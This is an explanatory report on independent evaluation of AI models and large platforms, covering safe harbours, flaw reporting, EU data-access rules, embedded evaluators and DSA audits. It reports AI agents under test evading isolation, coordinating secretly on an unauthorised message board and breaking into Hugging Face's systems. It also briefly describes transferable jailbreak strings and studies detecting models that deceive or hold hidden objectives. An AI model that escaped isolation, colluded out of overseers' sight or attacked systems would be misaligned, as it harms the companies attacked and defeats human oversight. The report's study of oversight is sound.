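A company's promise not to sue testers binds only that company, so a prosecutor could still charge them. The promise also would not make it legal to generate images that are illegal to possess. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a later administration can withdraw that policy. Because the policy concerns security, it may not cover tests for racial bias or bad medical advice. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that governments may have to write protection from prosecution into law.

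How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends on who decides whether they acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research in 2024, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. A researcher whose results embarrass the company can't rely on such protection. Longpre and colleagues want good faith to be judged by whether the researcher followed published rules, which a court could check afterwards. They argue that this gives attackers no new protection, because an attacker who breaks the rules can still be sued. The argument is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway, but less so for account suspensions, because an attacker can do harm while the account stays open.

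Two proposals aim to protect researchers' accounts from suspension. In the first, universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance, give them traceable API keys and answer for any misuse. This works well against attackers, but a company that can recognise researchers' keys can also show researchers a better-behaved system, and a nurse or search marketer with a good idea may have no institution to vouch for them. In the second, the company reviews suspensions afterwards through an independent appeals process. Testers look like any other user until the company stops them, so their results better reflect what users get. But the suspension interrupts the study, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the appeal succeeds.

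Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven companies and marked only Cohere's safe harbour as fully meeting their criterion. OpenAI extended its safe harbour beyond security to cover "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope somewhat unclear. In all the cases they describe, the safe harbour is a promise that the company wrote itself and can change.

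### Whom do you tell about a flaw?

In software security, someone who finds a hole usually tells the maker privately, gives it time to release a fix, and then publishes. Many companies also pay for such reports. In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk on a proposal for extending the practice to AI, Longpre (2025) says Google alone paid $12 million in a year. Longpre says that some people who find AI flaws other than security holes tell nobody because they don't know where to report them, some email a single company, and some post them on social media before anyone else can claim the discovery.

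The proposal consists of legal protection, rewards and a shared reporting system. A user, journalist or researcher would fill in a standard form with the details a company needs to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. The system would then send the report to everyone who could help fix the flaw.

Passing flaw reports on to other companies matters more for AI than for most software because different companies' models often have the same flaws. In 2023 researchers used freely downloadable models to find strings of apparent nonsense that, when added to a forbidden request, got a model to answer it. The same strings sometimes worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Telling only OpenAI would have left the other two exposed, and publishing at once would have taught attackers the method. Flaws also spread to the products that other businesses build on a model. According to Stanford HAI,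 Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that it isn't clear whom to inform when a flaw affects both a model's developer and everybody who uses its API. Longpre gives the example of poisoned training data, which might have to be reported to the data's supplier as well as to firms such as Cursor and Perplexity that build on other companies' models.

The comparison with software has limits. A programmer can usually fix a software hole and confirm the fix, whereas retraining a model may only make a bad answer rarer. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw, such as whether a reply is biased. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, presented a reporting framework at the workshop with a procedure for settling such disputes. The customary 90 days of silence also suit some flaws better than others. Secrecy makes sense for a jailbreak, which attackers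 could use. If an assistant gives parents the wrong dose of a medicine, publishing helps the parents and hardly anyone else, so the company should have much less time.

Companies have adopted parts of this approach. By April 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had started paying for some reports of flaws beyond ordinary security, while Longpre's team still hoped to build its shared system. In October 2025 Google introduced a separate reward programme for AI bugs, but it excluded jailbreaks and harmful content. Google asks people to report those through the product's feedback button, which gives outsiders no way to tell whether anybody reads their reports.

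### Getting data under European law

Safe harbours and reward programmes depend on a company's goodwill. Article 40 of the DSA instead obliges the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers data, through two routes. The research must contribute to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health, children or fundamental rights.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
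|---|---|---|
| Example | Posts that anyone can see | Records of the platform's own experiments |
| In use since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who decides on an application | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is based |
| Must the researcher belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |

The route to non-public data, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain it, works as follows:

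1. The researcher decides what data to request. Platforms have to publish catalogues of what they hold, but the catalogues need not be complete, and researchers may ask for things that aren't listed.
2. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the regulator at home or to the one where the platform is based. For most large platforms the latter is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. The application must meet seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists. Besides belonging to a research organisation, applicants must be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, ask for no more than they need, study systemic risks or measures against them, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
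4. If the researcher applied at home, the home regulator gives an opinion. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision, normally within 80 working days.
5. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which fixes what the platform must provide and how. The platform may have to send the researcher a copy, or the researcher may have to analyse sensitive data inside a secure system without taking any away.
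6. The platform can ask for changes, for instance because it doesn't have the data. Commercial sensitivity isn't automatically a reason to refuse, though it can justify stricter security. The platform can propose mediation, but the regulator has the last word.
7. The researcher gets access under those conditions, and the regulator publishes a summary of the request.

This procedure answers the Cambridge Analytica objection about as fully as any could, because an official checks the researcher, the purpose and the security before any data is shared. Nobody did this for Kogan. The procedure is also slow and demanding. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, nearly eleven months after the route opened, Weller told the conference that regulators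 had approved none.

Goanta and Iamnitchi have published an account of one rejection. With a colleague, they asked for TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including users' reports of rule-breaking and posts that TikTok's faulty API failed to return. They applied on the day the website opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. For example, it found that they hadn't proved they were researchers because their documents weren't in one of its official languages, although they worked full-time at Dutch universities. It also wanted a better justification for requesting the data and more detail on security.

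The applicants blame themselves for much of this. They wrote the application like a request for a research grant, but it is a legal procedure that should involve the university's lawyers and security officers from the start. They also applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance. These early failures don't show that the route is closed. Regulators ask several rounds of questions before deciding, so the lack of approvals is partly due to unfinished cases. But 80 working days is about four months, and some of the AI models in the studies described earlier disappeared from their products in less time than that. The route therefore suits lasting questions, such as how a feed treats teenagers, better than recently discovered faults.

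### X's fine and what followed

The route to public data is older, and it led to the first penalty in December 2025, when the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. According to Marsh and Seiling, who reviewed the decision after Republicans in the US House of Representatives published it, X had no procedure for judging applications and approved none for five months after the duty to give researchers access took effect. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled the applications part-time, and X sometimes kept researchers waiting for over a month but required them to reply within two weeks.

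Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had failed to get data from X, and Seiling coordinates a project that tracks applications for such data, so neither is a neutral observer. But their figures come from the Commission's decision, which drew on X's internal documents.

The decision also settles some questions for other platforms, unless a court overturns it. A platform may not refuse researchers because they live outside the EU or aren't affiliated with an institution. Eligible researchers may scrape public data without asking first, and the platform's terms may not prohibit it. This goes further than *Sandvig v. Barr* and *Van Buren*, which limited prosecutions but not what a platform's terms may prohibit. In practice, the platform may still block a scraper it detects, and the researcher then has to prove eligibility to get the block lifted.

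EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026. X promised eligible researchers free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid them to scrape. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how an outside auditor would check it. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan.

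X has rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications for data access, while TikTok has approved about three quarters, according to conference notes on Bruns's blog, snurb.info. These figures rely at least partly on what researchers choose to report. Approval doesn't guarantee useful data. Bekavac and Mayer found many posts missing from both TikTok's and Meta's research tools, and in October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that neither company was giving adequate access. The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't clearly define "publicly accessible" data, as *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) points out, so each platform can choose a narrow reading until somebody challenges it.

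In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The duties begin four months after designation, so researchers can use Article 40 with ChatGPT only from December. The route to public data will probably help them little, because only the user sees a conversation. The route to non-public data could in principle supply the information about real conversations that outside tests of assistants most lack, such as how often parents mention a second medicine when they ask about a dose. Those conversations are among the most private records any company holds, so a regulator would be right to let researchers count them inside a secure system without taking copies.

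## What do evaluators gain and lose when a company lets them in?

A company can remove most of the obstacles that outside testers face by inviting some of them in. It can promise not to close their accounts, show them what happens inside the model, and let them read documents and question staff. But it usually decides who comes, what they look at and how much they can publish. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invites outsiders to confirm its safety claims, guard against blind spots and make risks more transparent. Evaluators accept such invitations because they can't answer some questions from the outside.

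### From outputs to staff

Suppose, again, that a parent asks an assistant about fever medicine and mentions a cold remedy the child has already taken. Each kind of access lets an evaluator ask something different about the assistant's answer.

| Access | What the evaluator can examine | What this could reveal about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The replies to inputs the evaluator chooses | Whether the dose is right |
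| Probabilities | How likely the model thought each next word was | Whether the right dose only narrowly beat a wrong one |
| Activations and weights | The values computed on the way to the reply, and the numbers set by training | Whether the model registered the cold remedy and then ignored it |
| Further training | The model after the evaluator has trained it a little more | Whether its caution survives small changes |
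| Documents and records | Training data, internal test results, logs | How often parents mention a second medicine |
| Staff | Explanations, doubts and disagreements | Whether anybody noticed the problem before launch |

A company can offer these in any combination, such as documents without weights.

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. With the weights, an evaluator can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. Researchers used this method on freely downloadable models to find strings of nonsense that also caused failures in ChatGPT. An evaluator who can train the model further may bring out dangerous abilities that its safety training only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documents, code and internal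 test results, because these show where problems are likely and whether the developer followed good practice. They say evaluators can limit the risk of leaking secrets by working through a secure interface or on the company's premises, under contracts like those that bind financial auditors.

The case for inspecting a model is strongest when evaluators want to know what it could do or why it behaves as it does. But inspecting the model can't replace testing the product, because the model is only one part of it.

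### How much does deeper access help?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access on three audit tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor. They varied how far the auditor could see into the audited model, how many of the model's answers it received, and the auditor's size, which they used as a proxy for computing power.

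They scored two of the tasks by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose a detector gives every reply a suspicion score *s*. If you pick one lie and one honest reply at random, the AUROC is the probability that the lie has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s_lie > s_honest) + ½ P(s_lie = s_honest)

For example, if three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a lie with an honest reply. The lie scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

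One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Access to the model's internals reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Increasing the number of answers from 4 to 100 reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided the auditor was reasonably large, and a larger auditor could help about as much. Internal access adds little because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs. For the same reason, *Gender Shades* and the audits of Facebook's adverts did not need it.

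In another task, the auditor had to catch a company that sometimes reported the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the yes-or-no answer flipped but still looked plausible. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, no matter how many answers it had or how large it was. This agrees with the proof by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues that answers alone can't reveal fairwashing. Seeing the model's raw score, which shows how close the decision was, added 0.08 on average. Seeing the layers inside the model added about another 0.11, much of it from the layer closest to the input. The resulting score was roughly 0.69, averaged over all the amounts of data and computing power, which is much better than guessing but would be a weak basis for accusing a company of fraud.

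In their third task, Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four downloadable language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the auditor had to pick out the lies without seeing the instructions. The table shows the auditor's average AUROC with and without access to one hidden layer (one set of activations from inside the model).

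| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 30 times as many transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company could therefore offer much less than full access and still give an evaluator most of what this task requires. The Mistral model was an exception, because deeper layers kept helping and more transcripts could make up for having no hidden layer.

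A detector with a score of 0.98 would still produce many false alarms if lies were rare. If its ratings of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, it can catch about 72% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, the detector would flag about 72 lies and 999 honest replies in every 100,000 replies.

A bigger problem is that the detectors worked poorly on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the detector had trained on to 0.67 on others, such as a model denying that it knew something dangerous. On one kind, the detectors for two of the models performed close to chance. More training data usually made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie, which would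 be missing when a model lies without being told to. An evaluator inside a company would mostly be looking for such lies, so 0.67 is probably the more relevant figure, although a better detector might beat it.

The results for fairness gaps and swapped answers come from small models with five inputs each, trained on synthetic data, so the exact numbers won't carry over to ChatGPT. But they suggest that a company that refuses access to internals can make up for it by offering a fairness auditor more queries and computing power. The same offer would not help an auditor who suspects swapped answers and has no independent source to compare them with.

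Goyal and colleagues did not test the value of documents, logs or conversations with staff. They mention an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access failed. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the experiment can't separate the value of one from the value of the other.

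### Meta's 2020 election experiments

The clearest example of what evaluators can lose comes from social media. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to study its effect on the US presidential election with 17 outside academics, led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the papers. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance so that neither side could quietly drop an unwelcome result. But Meta's staff changed users' feeds, held the raw data and ran much of the analysis.

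In one experiment, randomly selected Facebook and Instagram users who had consented got a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual ranked one. The study, published in *Science* in July 2023, included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, counting those who kept the ranked feed. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. No outsider could have run this experiment without Meta, because browser extensions like the one Stray and colleagues used don't work in the phone apps.

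Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison followed the project as its independent observer and reported on it in the same issue of *Science*. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but thought it should not be a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta had set much of the agenda, and the academics relied on its staff to learn what data existed. Even researchers with a strong right to publish can't request data they don't know exists.

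A later dispute exposed another weakness. Around the election, Meta introduced emergency measures to limit misinformation in its ranked feed that were in force during much of the experiment. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues, using other Facebook data, estimated that the measures had cut the share of misinformation in users' news feeds by at least 24%. They argued that the experiment had therefore made Facebook's usual ranking look better than it was. The original researchers defended their work. Meta had announced some of the measures at the time.

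Because Meta assigned users to the feeds at random, the experiment fairly compares a chronological feed with the ranked feed that Facebook ran in those months. But it can't show the effects of the ranked feed in ordinary times, which is what readers wanted to know. The academics had agreed on their methods in advance, but Meta could still change the system during the study.

### Six days at OpenAI

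Outside evaluators faced tighter limits in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three people: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, and a contractor for another research group, Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and work together. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised.

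The evidence of this was in OpenAI's internal records, which included the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other, so outsiders could not have discovered it by sending questions to ChatGPT. Testing a model just before its public release would not have helped either, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, was hoping to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument holds regardless.

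According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that wasn't public. If they found an eighth question in the records, they had no right to pursue it. Without the model, they could reconstruct what the agents had done but could not test how often they would do it again. Redactions can prevent readers from checking the reasoning behind a conclusion. These limits may have been reasonable to accept in exchange for quick access, at least for a first account of an emergency. But Goyal and colleagues call it the only external investigation, so no other team could fill the gaps.

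### What OpenAI's embedded assessors can and can't do

In September 2026, after the breach, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They were METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

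Two of the assessors have published detailed terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes that project's rules for publication. The table compares both projects with the Hugging Face inquiry.

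| | Hugging Face inquiry | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on site | Three people, six days | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Seven agreed questions | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| A notable limit | Could not query the main model | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently | Can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
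| What OpenAI may redact or ask to redact | Anything not public | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The new assessors will have much more time than the August investigators and can see material that no outsider could. Transluce will be able to read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from past training and tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Mowshowitz welcomes this because OpenAI is doing it voluntarily, but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

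In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' scope was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

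This restriction matters because staff can tell evaluators what to look for. Wagner's academics had the same difficulty, since they depended on Meta's employees to find out what data existed. An employee who thinks a safety test is badly designed may say so over lunch but not in a meeting the company has arranged. The remark may be wrong, so it is reasonable for Apollo to need some confirmation before publishing it, but OpenAI supplies that confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but readers won't learn what the employee said.

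The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models may do more to limit what the public learns. Its staff will have access to at least one such model, and some of the most serious incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, involved unreleased models. If the worst behaviour they find is in that model, they can report it to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public. The committee may be able to act on the report, but outsiders would have no way to tell whether it did.

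But Apollo and Transluce have kept the right to describe the limits they worked under, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether a team found no deception or wasn't allowed to look for it.

### Who controls the report?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had publicly promised them "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

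Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. The sources are anonymous and the negotiations were still going on, so the report is better evidence of what the companies asked for than of what they got.

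Companies have good reasons to want some control. Evaluators inside an AI company may learn how it trains its models, and they would still know this if they later worked for a rival. Even API access can help competitors copy a model, as Goyal and colleagues point out, and access to internals exposes more. Companies also have security concerns, such as the jailbreaks that outsiders report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out for assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication. Transcripts may also contain customers' private information.

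These reasons justify removing particular details from a report or delaying it, but they don't justify giving the company a right to approve its conclusions. An evaluator can report that a safeguard fails without printing the prompt that defeats it. Anthropic's worry that new firms may misunderstand its models is also reasonable, but Anthropic could point out factual errors and let the evaluator decide whether to correct them. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose giving companies structured opportunities to correct mistakes, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions.

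Trade secrets are harder, because the same fact can be commercially valuable and essential for judging a risk. For example, a company might have found that a certain training method makes its model more capable but also more deceptive. An evaluator couldn't explain the deception without mentioning the method. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions. The wording of the contract then matters a lot, because nearly everything embedded evaluators learn is non-public, and a right to request the removal of "non-public information" could apply to almost any of their evidence.

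Two other measures under discussion in October would protect secrets but have serious drawbacks. One was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work, which would probably discourage employees from speaking openly. The other was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make leaks less likely, but few organisations have the necessary skills. METR has recently assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI, and such a rule might deprive the public of the people best placed to compare the two companies.

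### Conditions for independence

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter in September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories include Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and Daniel Ho, one of the three authors of the study of access. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
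2. Companies should let in several organisations with different expertise, and encourage them to report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. Companies may ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be safe if they publish them.
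5. Evaluators should have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data may be excluded.

OpenAI's pilot meets some of these conditions. It involves four organisations, and Transluce takes no money from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. But the access is narrower than that demanded in the letter, and the terms let OpenAI ask Transluce to redact any non-public information. Goodfire's independence is less clear. It will publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

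Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Accenture to bring its Claude models to business customers. That partnership seems hard to reconcile with the letter's condition about other significant business. Faculty may still do honest work, but a critical report could hurt a product that Accenture helps sell.

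Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about technology and society, doubts that even the evaluators behind the letter are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that many of the forum's 12 member organisations have ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he says the forum's detailed independence rules overlook recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers.

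Shared staff and donors don't prove that a report is biased, and former employees often know best where to look. But a stricter rule on job offers would be easy to write, and the forum would lose little by adopting one. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, because an organisation that specialises in embedded evaluation needs access more than it needs any one fee.

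METR's experience is mildly reassuring because it shows that embarrassing work doesn't always end an evaluator's access. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach in August, and OpenAI invited it back in November. A METR report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research also caused alarm that month. These cases can't show whether evaluators softened anything to keep their access, because neither side would have a reason to disclose it.

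### Four levels of assurance

A reader who reads that "independent experts assessed the model" can't tell whether the experts spent four months with the company's records or a weekend with its API. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. The levels apply to audits of "frontier" AI, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the best.

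| Level | Basis of the audit | What the auditor could conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | How a particular system behaves, assuming that information is right | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's word | How well the company manages risk more broadly, as well as how its systems behave | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
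| AAL-3 | Few assumptions taken for granted, across all relevant systems and processes | Much the same with greater confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, with the strongest checks on the company's evidence | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, not the safety of the system, so a damning AAL-2 report deserves more trust than a glowing AAL-1 report. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits, including Apollo, METR and Transluce, so they stand to gain if companies accept the scheme. They do admit that nobody can yet perform audits at the two highest levels, which counts in their favour.

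OpenAI's embedded assessors have some of the deeper access associated with AAL-2, but each looks at only part of the company, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Calling the pilot an audit of OpenAI would therefore be misleading. The assessors can't freely choose which records to read or whom to question, so none of them will be able to rule out that the company is withholding something important. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that access to internals would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, since even their auditors with full access missed a good deal of manipulation.

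Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one no longer holds, because a system may change soon after an audit. Findings from a six-week pilot can't lapse this way unless somebody keeps checking those assumptions after the evaluators have left.

The scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues covers rogue agents, but also harms to ordinary users, such as false medical information, addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI's four pilots focus on whether its models deceive, misbehave or escape monitoring during training and internal use. Those risks are serious, and only insiders can investigate them properly. But none of the announced assessments is designed to measure how often ChatGPT advises parents to give a dangerous dose of medicine, although OpenAI's logs contain the conversations needed to do so.

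## Do audits required by law work?

OpenAI chose to invite its embedded assessors and decides what they may see. By contrast, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. These audits have exposed many faults in procedures and paperwork, and companies have fixed some of them. Auditors have learned much less about how the algorithms affect users, and they have often given no opinion on the duties that the European Commission suspects a company of breaking.

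### How an audit under the DSA works

The DSA sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detail:

1. The Commission designates the platforms and search engines that are above the DSA's size threshold. With ChatGPT there are now 28, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.
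2. The company chooses an auditor, checks its independence and expertise, and pays it. The fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have sold the company related consulting in the previous year.
3. The company gives the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks by which it judges its own compliance.
4. The auditor may demand any data it needs, including personal data. It may also interview staff, enter premises and use the company's test systems, and the company may not interfere with its methods.
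5. For each obligation the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.
6. If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company has a month to adopt them, or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead.
7. The company sends the reports to the regulators and publishes them within three months, minus confidential details.

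A negative audit opinion carries no penalty. The Commission can use the opinion, but it has to establish a breach itself before it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The regulation entitles these auditors to wider access than OpenAI has given its assessors. They may also run the kinds of test described earlier, since the regulation mentions scraping and adversarial testing of live systems. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons. Its first audit can take up to a year from then, so the public may not see a report on ChatGPT until early 2028.

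### Two rounds of results and part of a third

The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG, an accounting firm, audits some of the platforms itself.

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions on single obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
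| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |

The overall opinions look far worse than the conclusions on individual obligations because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that met 74 of 75 obligations would get the same overall opinion as one that met none, so these opinions are nearly useless for comparing companies.

The conclusions on single obligations are more informative, and some point to definite faults. A platform must tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how they can appeal. In the second round, 43% of audits reached a negative conclusion on this duty, up from 15% a year earlier. An auditor can check it by comparing the reports a platform received with the replies it sent, and a company that fails knows what to fix. On the duty to process such reports promptly and carefully, negative conclusions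 fell from 36% to 14%.

The general improvement is harder to interpret. Four services were new in the second round, including Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, which received the only fully positive overall opinion. KPMG's three shares also add up to 100% in both years, so they seem to exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Those obligations made up 17% to 20% of the total for Facebook, Instagram and the fashion retailer Zalando in 2025.

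By December 1, 2026, companies had published part of the third round of reports. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Because some reports are still missing, there is no count of audit opinions yet to compare with KPMG's.

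### What does a positive opinion mean?

The DSA uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel read most of the first reports and found that the large accounting firms let the platforms decide what these words require. The contract between Meta and its auditor, EY, stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook counted a decision on a user's complaint as "timely" if it came within 72 hours. It defined posting illegal content "frequently" as doing so seven times in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

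This can make a rule very easy to satisfy. The DSA forbids platforms to show a user adverts based on profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors treated this rule on different platforms. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted users' stated ages as reasonable certainty, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 counted as an adult. For YouTube, EY reported that the service sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no error rate.

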